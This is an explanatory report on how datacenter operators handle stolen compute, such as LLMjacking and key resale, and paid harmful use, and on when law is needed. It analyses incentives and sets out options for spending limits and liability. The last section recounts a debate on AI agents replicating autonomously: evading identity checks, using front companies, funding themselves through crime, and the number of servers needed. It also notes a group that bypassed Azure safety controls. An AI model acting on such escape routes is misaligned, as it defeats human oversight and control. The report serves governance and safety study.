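# How private datacenters deal with stolen computing power and harmful paying customers, and when a law is needed

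## Who runs datacenters, and the two kinds of abuse

A datacenter is a building that houses many computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Datacenters run websites and payment systems and store company records. They also run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), since training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. Few companies build their own datacenters. Most rent capacity, often from a seller on another continent whose staff they never meet.

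Someone can abuse this trade in two ways, by taking computing power without paying for it or by paying for it and using it to do harm. The abuser may be a criminal, a state, or an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that takes actions by itself) working without anyone's permission. How far governments can leave either problem to the companies that run the machines depends on what those companies know about their customers, what they can see, and what they stand to lose.

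### The sellers of computing power

An operator is a company that runs a datacenter or sells the use of machines in one. Several operators can be involved in supplying computing power to one user. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a US export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, recognised that one party may own the building, another guard it, another own the chips, and another use them.

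In colocation, several companies lease racks for their own servers in one facility and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, put colocation at more than 90 percent of public datacenters and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The landlord knows who signed the lease, and it can measure the power a tenant draws and log who enters the facility. But colocation companies supply space and power and do not manage their customers' data, as Uptime Institute points out. A tenant may also rent its machines to others. Data Center Dynamics reported that Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, fills gaps in its coverage with large blocks of colocation space, and in that case the landlord does not know who uses the machines.

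A cloud company rents out servers over the internet, a service that US rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Bureau of Industry and Security runs US export controls. Its draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defined IaaS as a service that lets customers run software of their choice while the seller controls most of the hardware. The definition covered both parts of a shared machine and whole "bare-metal" servers. Cloud companies told the Bureau that they collect no uniform set of information about new customers, though they normally ask for an email address and a means of payment.

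Sellers gather much more once the customer has signed up. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed the privacy policies of large and small sellers, from AWS and Google Cloud to the chip renters CoreWeave and Lambda, and interviewed six of them about technical data. Sellers keep names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, much of which customers can fake. Billing records of which machines a customer rented, and for how many hours, are very hard to fake. Sellers also record power use and traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some record how hard each chip is working. They do not normally inspect the customer's code or data, and they deliberately design their systems that way.

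Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on. Hashrate Index's *Neoclouds* reports that most of them rent bare machines, without the managed software that the big clouds add. A company that rents out a bare machine has less of its own software running on it, so it probably sees less of what happens there. Renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $2.65 an hour on a one-year contract in May 2026, up from $1.95 a year earlier, according to the price index cited in measuredai's *Neoclouds*.

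Resellers open an account with one of these companies and resell its computing capacity. Some are established technology firms, and CRN's *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* describes GPU rental companies courting such partners with special programmes. The company that owns the machines treats the reseller as its customer and relies on it to identify the users, which it may not do. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained that foreign resellers "might not track identity", which would leave the police unable to learn from either company who the user was.

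The last type of business is the AI company that sells a model's answers. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, while training is the process in which the model learns from data. An AI company's customers don't get a machine to use. Their software sends a question with an API key, a secret string of characters that gives access to the service and identifies the account to bill, and receives an answer. The question has to reach the model in readable form, so an AI company can read what its customers ask, which a landlord or a cloud company ordinarily can't. Some AI companies rent their machines from a cloud company, which then has one very large customer and doesn't know who is asking the questions.

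### Identity checks and monitoring

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, both before and during the sale. Banks developed the practice, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending it to large purchases of computing power. The Bureau's draft would have required cloud companies to collect at least a customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used to reach the account. For corporate customers, they would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds key personnel and the stated purpose of the purchase to the list.

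Egan and Heim thought such checks could also hinder an AI system that tried to acquire computing power for itself, perhaps to run copies of itself, because it would have to pass as a legitimate legal entity. This helps only if someone investigates beyond the documents. When the Bureau consulted companies, some doubted that identity checks would work, because capable attackers know how to get around them. A customer refused by one seller can also spread its work across several others. And the checks don't stop a thief who takes over an account after its real owner has passed them.

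Monitoring means watching a customer's workload (whatever they run on the operator's machines) after the sale. The operator can do this from outside, by measuring chip-hours, power draw and network traffic, or from inside, by reading code, data or questions put to a model. Outside signals can suggest what kind of job is running (workload classification) but reveal little about its purpose. Reading from inside reveals more but is more intrusive, and confidential computing, a hardware protection that hides data even from the operator, can make it impossible.

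### Stolen compute and paid harmful use

Stolen compute is computing power used without the consent of whoever pays for it. How the operator behaves depends on who bears the loss.

- The operator bears it when somebody opens an account with a false name or a stolen card, runs up a bill and disappears.
- The customer bears it when a thief gets hold of a password or an API key and the charges land on the owner's account. The thief can use the access himself or resell it, a business known as LLMjacking when the goods are access to AI models (LLM stands for large language model).
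- The owner of a machine bears it when an intruder breaks in and runs his own work there. If the machine stands in a colocation hall, the landlord still collects its rent, and any rise in power use goes on the tenant's account.

A case can change category after the theft. If the operator cancels the customer's bill for the stolen computing power, the operator bears the loss instead. The customer may force the operator to do this by refusing to pay.

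Customers who put a datacenter to harmful use pay for the computing power or model answers they buy, so they leave no unpaid bill, and the damage falls on people outside the sale. The Bureau's draft described foreign hackers who rent US servers for espionage and data theft, then quickly move to replacement servers. One way to use AI for harm is to buy answers from a hosted model, in which case the AI company may see the requests. A Chinese state-sponsored group did this in the autumn of 2025, when it built an attack system around Claude Code, the programming tool of the AI company Anthropic.

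A user can also rent chips and run his own model, usually an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download. No AI company is then involved, only the seller of computing power, which does not normally look at what its customers run. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that this route is becoming more useful because extra computing power at the inference stage can make up for a weaker model. They cite an experiment in which a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, used extra inference computing power to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

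### When an operator has reason to act

Leaving aside the conscience of its managers, an operator will check its customers and cut off abusers when

L + R + qF > C + S

L is the loss from abuse that the operator bears, and R is the damage to its reputation. F is the penalty for letting abuse happen and q is the chance of having to pay it, so qF is the expected penalty. On the other side, C is the cost of the checks and S is the sales lost because of them, both to abusers who would have paid and to honest customers who dislike being asked for documents. Harm to outsiders has no term of its own and counts only if it affects the operator through R or qF.

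Some evidence exists on the size of these terms, most of it about C. The Bureau estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes to identify and verify one customer and keep the records. That comes to about $39 at the $118 an hour it assumed for an operations manager, including overheads. Its estimate for the whole US industry ranged widely, from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, because it did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837.

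Reputation puts less pressure on operators than one might expect, because outsiders struggle to tell a careless operator from an unlucky one. Good practice against abuse is voluntary for companies that host websites and servers, and *Security Reputation Metrics* (2023) notes that they differ widely in following it. Published rankings could reward the careful companies, but a ranking by raw abuse counts would mostly penalize companies for how their business is structured. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2017) found that a hosting company's own security efforts had only a minor effect on the amount of abuse counted in its network, compared with structural features of the business. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) suggests that security is unlikely to be a high priority in shared hosting, where competition is fierce and margins are low, though it treats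 this as speculation in need of data.

Egan and Heim found in 2023 that US cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. The Bureau's 2024 draft would have required these checks for foreign customers, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. Pressure has since come from export law. Under a rule released in November 2026, the Bureau expects exporters of AI chips to keep records of the know-your-customer checks at the foreign datacenters they supply, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

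This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. A GPU rental company takes on 500 new customers a year, including one abuser who uses $100,000 worth of chip time. Checking new customers costs $40 each, or $20,000 in total, and always catches the abuser. The checks also drive away honest customers worth $20,000, but the company can resell half of any freed chip time, which cuts that loss to $10,000. Running costs are small enough to ignore, and there is no penalty yet.

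| Situation (invented numbers) | Own loss (L) | Reputation (R) | Checks (C) | Lost sales (S) | L + R against C + S | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the operator | $50,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 against $30,000 | Yes |
| Theft from a customer, who pays the bill | $0 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 against $80,000 | No |
| Harmful customer who pays | $0 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 against $80,000 | No |

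In the first situation, the operator loses revenue on the half of the stolen time that it could have sold. It runs checks even without a law, but if they caught only half of the thieves, the benefit would fall to $27,500, less than the checks cost.

When the thief uses a customer's account and the customer pays, the operator earns $100,000 from the theft, only half of which it would have earned otherwise. Stopping the theft therefore costs it $50,000 in sales. The check needed here is monitoring for odd usage, which costs the same as KYC in this example. With these numbers, the operator gains from stopping the theft only if it would otherwise cancel more than 65 percent of the customer's bill. If it would cancel the whole bill, it is in the same position as in the first row, with an even stronger reason to act.

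Stopping a harmful customer who pays costs the datacenter $75,000 more than it saves, so the expected penalty for not doing so has to exceed $75,000. For a customer who brought in $100,000, the fine must therefore be above $1.5 million if the authorities catch one case in 20, or above $300,000 if they catch one in four. Cheaper checks alone would not be enough, because even with free checks the datacenter would lose $60,000 in sales to avoid $5,000 in damage to its reputation.

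These figures depend heavily on the market. If a company can resell every freed hour immediately, it loses no sales by turning a customer away, and the penalty needed drops from $75,000 to $15,000. If it can't resell any of them, the penalty needed rises to $135,000. measuredai described 2026 as a seller's market with scarce capacity. If that is right, GPU rental companies would lose unusually little money by refusing a suspicious customer now, and their current behavior would be a poor guide to what they will do when chips are idle.

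## Stolen keys, hijacked cloud accounts and unpaid bills

Criminals stole computing power long before they had AI models to run on it. In cryptojacking, an intruder breaks into a company's machines or cloud account and mines cryptocurrency at the company's expense. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described an attack in which intruders used stolen cloud credentials to target ten hosted AI models. They planned to sell the access to other criminals while the owner of the account paid for it. Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking.

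The main account of the trade's growth since then is *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. During 2026 Mandiant dealt with several such cases at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thief's access. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy*, Jamie Collier, an adviser in the Google group, told journalists in Warsaw that his colleagues had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year and were now watching a real ecosystem emerge.

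Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security services. They meet the victims who ask for help, who probably have the largest bills, so the million-dollar cases are a poor guide to the typical theft. In *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026), Allan Juma of the security company ESET said that large telecoms companies and banks had become the main targets in South Africa, but conceded that there was little data on the country.

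### From a stolen key to a monthly subscription

A thief can start with an API key or with a credential for a whole cloud account. The key lets the thief query the models it covers. The cloud credential is more dangerous to its owner because it may let the thief change the account itself. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes several incidents in which intruders switched on AI services that had been off. A company can therefore receive a large bill for AI models it has never used.

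Keys leak in ordinary ways, such as phishing, password-stealing software, badly protected file stores and code repositories, and tampered software packages that developers unknowingly install, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Owners can also lose keys that someone else stores for them, as users of the programming tool OpenCode discovered in October 2026.

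The thieves then test which keys work. Google's researchers saw one group do this with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. A company that watches only for high spending won't notice the theft until the thieves are already using the key and spending rises.

Few thieves need hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of model answers for themselves, so many stolen keys end up with resellers, which Google calls LLM mixers and Unit 42 calls transfer stations. A subscriber sends a question to the reseller's server, which forwards it to the AI company with a stolen key and returns the answer. When one key stops working, the server uses another. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that the reseller keeps the subscriber's fee and the key's owner gets the bill. The AI company receives a question with a valid key that belongs to a real customer.

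Often the thief and the reseller are different people. In one investigation, Google found one group breaking into companies and a second group working with it to sell what it stole. The supply is unreliable. A reseller called Jet Night has announced several outages to its subscribers, and Google thinks the likely cause was victims discovering the theft and cancelling their keys.

Unit 42 describes a grey market in which many of the sellers rely on stolen credentials and many of the subscribers are software developers looking for cheap access. The developers also take a risk, because the reseller can read whatever they send and may secretly give them a worse model than the one they paid for. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* had already found other motives in 2024. AI companies had banned some of the buyers, and others lived in countries under sanctions, so a stolen key gave them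 a way around identity checks.

Eilon Cohen and Ariel Fogel, of the company Pillar Security, set up honeypots, decoy servers that looked like companies' own AI systems left open to the internet. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel linked some of this traffic to one supply chain. Bots searched the internet for unprotected servers, and two to eight hours later other machines tested what the bots had found. A marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. It accepted PayPal and rented its servers from a bulletproof host, a company that ignores complaints about crime.

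The 35,000 sessions came from several groups over 40 days, and not all were attempts to resell AI access. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign that was looking for ways from AI systems into companies' files and databases. Researchers also can't tell from a honeypot how many real servers the marketplace had access to. The decoys imitated machines that companies run for themselves. A thief who gets into a real one uses the owner's chips and electricity, and no AI company sends a bill, so an owner with spare capacity may never find out.

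Some thieves use stolen computing power themselves instead of selling it. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group, which it labels UNC6508, of running AI models inside cloud accounts it had already broken into. According to Techzine, the models were open-weight, so the group could use them without any AI company seeing its questions. This case involved both stolen computing power and harmful use, and only the victim and the cloud company were in a position to notice.

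### What the stolen access is worth

Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it advertises as the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate plan costs between $100 and $250. Help Net Security reports that one of the service's suppliers of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, which left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

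To pay for $1 million of model use honestly, Jet Night would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 each. The 500,000 calls cost roughly $2 each, so one subscription covers about 30 calls a month, or one a day, which is very little for a plan sold as unlimited. Google infers from the price gap that the service can only make a profit with stolen keys.

The price alone wouldn't prove that the service relies on stolen access. Any flat-rate plan loses money on heavy users and earns it back from light ones, so an honest reseller with enough light users might survive on $60. The $2 average also comes from one burst of calls, and ordinary subscribers may ask questions that cost much less to answer. The inference is convincing mainly because Google also traced stolen keys to the service, and the outages fit a business whose supply keeps getting cut off.

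On the marketplace that Cohen and Fogel found, sellers receive 40 to 60 cents for model use that normally costs a dollar. The keys themselves have become more expensive. Google reported in September 2026 that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled during the year, and Collier added that criminals pay little for a personal account but will pay for a company's. Infor.pl attributes the increase to growing demand, but it could also be that victims are cancelling stolen keys faster, which would make working ones scarcer.

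### How long the thief has

The charges equal the rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone stops it. In the Jet Night case the rate was about $125,000 an hour. The rate was much lower in a theft from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents from a personal cloud server, and a software fault disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the server, took an API key from it and used the key for three weeks. The stolen model answers were worth about $600,000, or roughly $1,190 an hour on average.

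| Time until somebody stops it | Charges at $125,000 an hour | Charges at $1,190 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $10,400 | $100 |
| 1 hour | $125,000 | $1,190 |
| 8 hours | $1 million | $9,500 |
| 3 weeks | $63 million | $600,000 |

Nobody would overlook the faster theft for three weeks, but at that speed even an hour is expensive. The slower theft did its damage because it went unnoticed for so long. METR's researchers routinely use models heavily and get many meaningless error messages, so neither the extra traffic nor the errors stood out. The organisation's dashboard did not show all users when the AI company was refusing requests for exceeding the rate limit. The key had no spending limit because keys of that kind could not have one at the time.

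The AI company had given METR the credits for free, so it could not bill anyone for the $600,000 of answers it supplied. Yet METR describes discovering the theft itself and then alerting the company, so an operator that bears the loss doesn't necessarily notice it. METR's account must have been among the hardest to judge from outside, though, because huge and irregular use was normal for it. The $600,000 is what the answers would have sold for, and supplying them cost the company less.

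Automatic limits react faster than people do. Shivam (2026), citing a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a May 2026 case in which an attacker made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling limited further activity. Throttling caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. Operators already need it to keep their services from overloading, so using it against theft adds little expense. Determined thieves can still get past it. In a case quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, one evaded the limits by constantly replacing the accounts he used. He also checked the victim's billing page to see how much he was costing them, so the victim could have seen the charges there too.

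Spending alerts can help if somebody reads them in time. At the Jet Night rate, a customer who slept through one would owe $1 million by morning. On the night of 16 October 2026, attackers got into an old system at OpenCode where some customers had stored their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* reports that one customer wrote that his spending alerts from all three companies went off before he went to bed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that OpenCode emailed the affected customers the next morning and notified the three AI companies. Customers mostly reported losing hundreds of dollars, and several lost more than $1,000.

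### Who pays, and who could have prevented it

By default, the customer pays. Amazon's standard customer agreement has for years made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless Amazon's own breach of the agreement caused it. Infor.pl describes the same practice in general terms, with the provider treating the stolen calls as normal use and charging the customer for them. Unit 42 found that victims have very little recourse to recover the money, and it warns that the cost could bankrupt a small business. In its own cases, the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the theft.

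Operators sometimes cover customers' losses. After the OpenCode break-in, Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought the attackers had, and OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to return the credits its customers had lost, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. OpenCode was also still reimbursing people. It was easy to be generous in this case because the break-in was public, the individual sums were small, and the customers hadn't been careless with their keys. A company that left a key in public code and ran up a $1 million bill would be in a weaker position, and nothing in the OpenCode case suggests it would be treated the same way.

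A refund costs the operator less than it saves the customer. If an AI company cancels a $1 million bill, it loses the electricity and whatever it could have earned by selling the chip time to someone else. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, that may be a small part of the million. A cloud company that sells another firm's model might lose more, if it still owes that firm its share. In general, though, even an operator that refunds every charge run up by thieves has less reason to prevent theft than its customers have.

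Spending limits would prevent the worst cases, but many providers apply them only if the customer asks. They bill for use at the end of the period, which Unit 42 explains as a way to avoid interrupting unpredictable workloads. ESET told Tredger that spending alerts warn only customers who have set them up, and Google advises using both budget alerts and caps. This leaves customers to protect themselves against a risk they may not know about. Vigliarolo (2026), in *Surprise AI bills leave AWS and Google Cloud users aghast*, described customers of both companies facing unexpected AI bills of tens of thousands of dollars. Default limits would have kept those bills down, whatever caused them.

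Another weakness of limits that the customer controls is that a thief who takes over an administrator's account can remove them and switch off the alerts, which Unit 42 says attackers do. The operator can make this harder by asking for confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a number it already has. If it did so whenever an account's spending reached ten times its highest previous month, a customer who had never spent more than $300 in a month would get the call at $3,000. The Jet Night thief would have reached that amount in under 90 seconds.

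Such a rule would sometimes cut off an honest customer whose product had suddenly become popular, just when an interruption would do the most harm. Customers who fear that more than theft could opt out. The rule would have done little for METR, where very large bursts of use were normal. For an ordinary small customer, the protection seems worth the occasional interruption. Yet many providers still leave it off, even though they are in the best position to prevent the loss, which their customers usually bear. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market will deal with theft by itself.

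### Theft from the operator itself

Cloud operators should be most likely to stop theft on their own when they are the ones left unpaid. The US prosecution of Charles O. Parks III, of Nebraska, is one test of this. According to the Justice Department, between January and August 2021 he opened accounts at two large cloud companies under various names and through companies of his own. He persuaded them to give him more computing power and let him pay later, and when they asked about his unusual activity and growing debts, he deflected their questions. He took about $3.5 million of computing and used it to mine roughly $970,000 in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

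Unlike sellers who can pass the bill on, the cloud companies watched the account, asked questions and wanted to be paid. They still lost millions over several months because the staff who should have been suspicious of a new customer also wanted a large one. A seller that grants credit to someone it barely knows takes a commercial risk, and signing up customers quickly means accepting some fraud. Checks that linked the various accounts to one man might have stopped him sooner. After losing this much, the companies had good reason to introduce such checks without a law requiring them.

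Parks got about 28 cents in cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing he took, well below the resale price of 40 to 60 cents on Cohen and Fogel's marketplace. The comparison is rough because the mining returns are from 2021 and the resale prices are from 2026, but it fits Google's expectation that criminals will come to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking. In both crimes, the customer whose account was hijacked normally gets the bill. When the thief opens the accounts himself, as Parks did, the operator bears the loss.

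Operators sometimes act when the immediate victims are their customers. In January 2025 Microsoft made public a civil suit against a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members had used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service. GBHackers (2025) reported that the group used the keys to create harmful content such as deepfakes. No regulator had told Microsoft to sue. The company got a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and in February it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

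The deepfakes make this a weaker example of self-policing than it seems. Sexual images of celebrities made with Microsoft's own service embarrass the company much more than an unpaid bill would. The group had also bypassed the service's safety controls, which a company selling AI to businesses can hardly ignore. It is hard to say whether Microsoft would have sued if the thieves had used the keys to write code. Such a lawsuit is also expensive, and a small GPU rental company could not easily bring one against people in four countries.

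An operator can cancel a key or close an account, but only a court can seize someone else's website or send a thief to prison. Theft of computing power is already a crime in the United States, and the Parks case needed no new law. The gap in the law concerns who bears the loss when the thief is never caught, which is likely to be the usual outcome for a reseller who takes anonymous payments from abroad.

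A legislature could close much of that gap without telling operators how to monitor anyone. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, which leaves banks with most of the loss and a strong reason to look for fraud. A similar limit for stolen keys would give operators the same reason to set default spending caps and question sudden jumps in use. Operators would object that customers would take less care of their keys, and that some would run up a large bill and then claim theft. Both objections are reasonable, given how many keys leak through their owners' mistakes. A legislature could address both by making customers pay a share of the loss, perhaps up to their normal monthly spending, and by excluding anyone who had turned off the default cap from the liability limit.

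## Renting AI chips without proof of identity

A customer with money can rent computing power without stealing anyone's key or password. In 2024, several AI safety researchers debated what would happen if that customer were an AI agent acting for itself. Whether sellers can keep such an agent out depends on what they require of new customers and how many chips they control.

### The 2024 disagreement

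The argument began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post by Segerie (31 May 2024). Here, an AI system replicates by copying itself to new machines and keeping the copies running without human help, and adapts by changing itself to escape detection and shutdown. Segerie imagined a chip that rents for $1 an hour. If a copy of the system can steadily earn more than the rent, it can pay for further copies, and their number grows exponentially until something limits it. He estimated a 60 percent chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control if such a system also learned to hide and resist shutdown.

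Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the danger was overrated for any system less capable than a superintelligence. He argued that a runaway agent would live on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find it. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. If it spent millions of dollars on chips, it would effectively be a large criminal organisation, which police have many ways to catch. More copies would make it easier to detect. Ngo granted that its crimes might be hard to prevent but thought its purchases of computing power were "relatively easy to stop".

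Hjalmar Wijk of the testing organisation METR disagreed about the payments. He wrote that he could buy or rent chips from many places with almost no identity checks, and that many untracked chips were spread around the world. If one group of countries tightened its rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. An agent could also work through human helpers or front companies, and it could split into dozens of separate groups so that discovering one wouldn't expose the rest. Governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgencies, even with great effort.

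Wijk argued only that runaway agents of roughly human ability would be hard to shut down completely. He did not expect them to get even 5 percent of the world's AI chips, and he thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply. He expected their position to worsen over time as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. He also did not think the skills needed to survive would be enough to take over or cause a major disaster.

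Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also doubted that governments could tightly control the legitimate market, which would mean controlling the sale and rental of ordinary servers with eight H100 chips each. He worried most about a future in which governments tried to slow AI development, because agents outside their control might carry on. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also cut off most of the agents' computing power.

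A reader then added that he had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before "without any KYC". He did not name the seller or say how he paid. This one anecdote shows at most that somebody could rent 24 advanced chips without a formal identity check. That casts doubt on "easy to stop" as a description of the market in 2024, though Ngo could answer that he meant what governments could do if they tried.

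Wijk and Ngo disagree less than it seems. Wijk's concession supports much of Ngo's position, because an agent confined to a small part of the chip supply can't keep up with the leading companies. They still disagree about how much harm a small, persistent agent could do, which depends partly on how many chips it needs.

### How many servers an agent would need

Wijk estimated this for a very large model, with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte each, the parameters take up 10 terabytes. Clore.ai's *Rent H100*, a page from a marketplace for rented chips, lists 80 gigabytes of memory per H100, so a server with eight of them holds 640 gigabytes. Twenty servers hold 12.8 terabytes, which leaves 2.8 terabytes for the computation itself.

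Each server would hold a twentieth of the model. The 20 servers would process each token (a piece of text about the length of a short word) in turn, each sending its intermediate result to the next. This setup depends on an ordinary network connection being fast enough. Wijk assumed a link of 1 gigabyte a second between servers and a model that uses only a quarter of its parameters for any one token, a common way to save computing power.

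| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to the next server per token | 32,768 numbers of 1 byte | about 32 kB |
| Most tokens the link can carry | 1 GB ÷ 32 kB | about 30,000 a second |
| Realistic rate | half of that | 15,000 a second |
| Operations per token on each server | 2 × 10 trillion ÷ 4 ÷ 20 | 250 billion |
| Operations per second on each server | 250 billion × 15,000 | 3.75 quadrillion |
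| Share of the server's capacity | 3.75 ÷ (8 × 1.979) | about 24 percent |

The factor of 2 in the fourth row stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The last row uses the H100's speed for one-byte numbers, which *Rent H100* lists as 1,979 trillion operations a second. The result agrees with Wijk's figure of 20 to 25 percent.

Wijk called the link speed borderline and warned that he had reconstructed the calculations hastily. If the model used one sixteenth of its parameters instead of a quarter, the servers would drop to about 6 percent of capacity but still produce 15,000 tokens a second. A slow link makes the agent waste most of the computing capacity it pays for, but the model can still run.

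Wijk's estimate suggests that a finished model can run on much more ordinary equipment than the largest clusters, the groups of chips joined by very fast connections that companies use to train leading models. A plan to track only those clusters could therefore miss it. But an agent would probably want all 20 servers in one place, because spreading them among 20 sellers would mean sending a lot of data between datacenters. At 15,000 tokens a second, each link would continuously carry about half a gigabyte a second, or 42 terabytes a day, which would be expensive and conspicuous. Keeping the servers together would make the agent a rather large customer of one seller, which could then examine the account.

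Smaller models make the agent's task easier. Greenblatt noted that storing the same 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each would lose some accuracy but shrink the model to 5 terabytes, which would fit on 8 to 12 servers. A model with 1 trillion parameters, about the size of the larger open-weight models of 2025, needs only two servers at one byte per parameter, so the reader with three servers already had enough memory for it.

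### What 160 chips cost

Twenty servers contain 160 chips. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures cover different sales and periods, so customers couldn't count on the gap as a discount. Clore.ai lists a spot price of $1.89. Nebius, one of the largest GPU rental companies, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

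| Price per chip-hour | 160 chips for an hour | For a day | For 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.89 (Clore.ai, spot) | $302 | $7,300 | $218,000 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $438 | $10,500 | $316,000 |
| $3.53 (median advertised) | $565 | $13,600 | $407,000 |
| $4.50 (Nebius, on demand) | $720 | $17,300 | $518,000 |

The rental cost has hardly changed since the argument. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put the H100 at about $2.85 an hour at the start of 2024, or about $456 an hour for 160 chips.

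Segerie's test was whether a copy of the system could earn its rent. Suppose, for illustration, that each working copy uses 50 tokens a second. The 20 servers then run 300 copies at once, and at an hourly rent of $2.74 a chip, each copy has to earn $1.46 an hour. A competent agent with steady paid work would easily earn more than that, though finding customers for 300 copies without attracting attention would be harder.

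In *AI Replication* (2024), Chris Rohlf, a security researcher writing as a sceptic, thought that freelance work and rewards for reporting software flaws could pay for the computing power an agent needs to copy itself, but probably not for training new models. A single reward can reach tens of thousands of dollars. He expected such a sum to last for months, depending on the workload, but $30,000 would pay for the 160 chips for less than three days. An agent could make much more from crime. Rohlf put the average ransom payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would pay for the chips for more than 15 months.

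Thieves could also raise money by selling stolen model answers. At the criminal resale price of 40 to 60 cents on the dollar, the answers taken with METR's key would have sold for $240,000 to $360,000, enough to pay for roughly three to five weeks of rent.

Rohlf nevertheless judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because he thought no existing model could break into well-defended systems in real time. That was a fair reading of the evidence in October 2024, but AI agents have since broken into outside companies' systems, so this part of his argument is now much weaker. His point that good isolation can keep an agent from reaching the internet at all still holds, and isolating an agent is easier than searching for it afterwards.

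An agent that only wanted answers would pay less to buy them from an AI company than to run its own model. The servers cost $438 an hour and produce 54 million tokens an hour, which comes to about $8 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, says in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that it was paying AI companies about $5 per million on average. The comparison is loose because AI companies charge different prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. If the agent paid more to run its own model, the likely reason would be to keep its questions hidden from an AI company.

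### What the sellers ask

SemiAnalysis reports that most of the AI chip rental market runs on contracts of six months or longer, with prices negotiated between the two companies, and that large GPU rental companies prefer terms of at least a year. A customer who wants such a contract has to talk to sales staff and often pay part of the price in advance. The staff will usually learn which company they are dealing with, though they may not check anyone's passport.

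In on-demand rental, the seller posts a fixed hourly price and customers start and stop machines as they like. SemiAnalysis says Runpod and Lambda have done well from this business. Testers for its *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU rental companies, found that a company called Hyperbolic accepted cryptocurrency, bank transfers and credit cards. A new H100 machine there was ready in under 25 seconds, the fastest they saw at any company, but the service then proved so unreliable that they eventually couldn't start machines at all.

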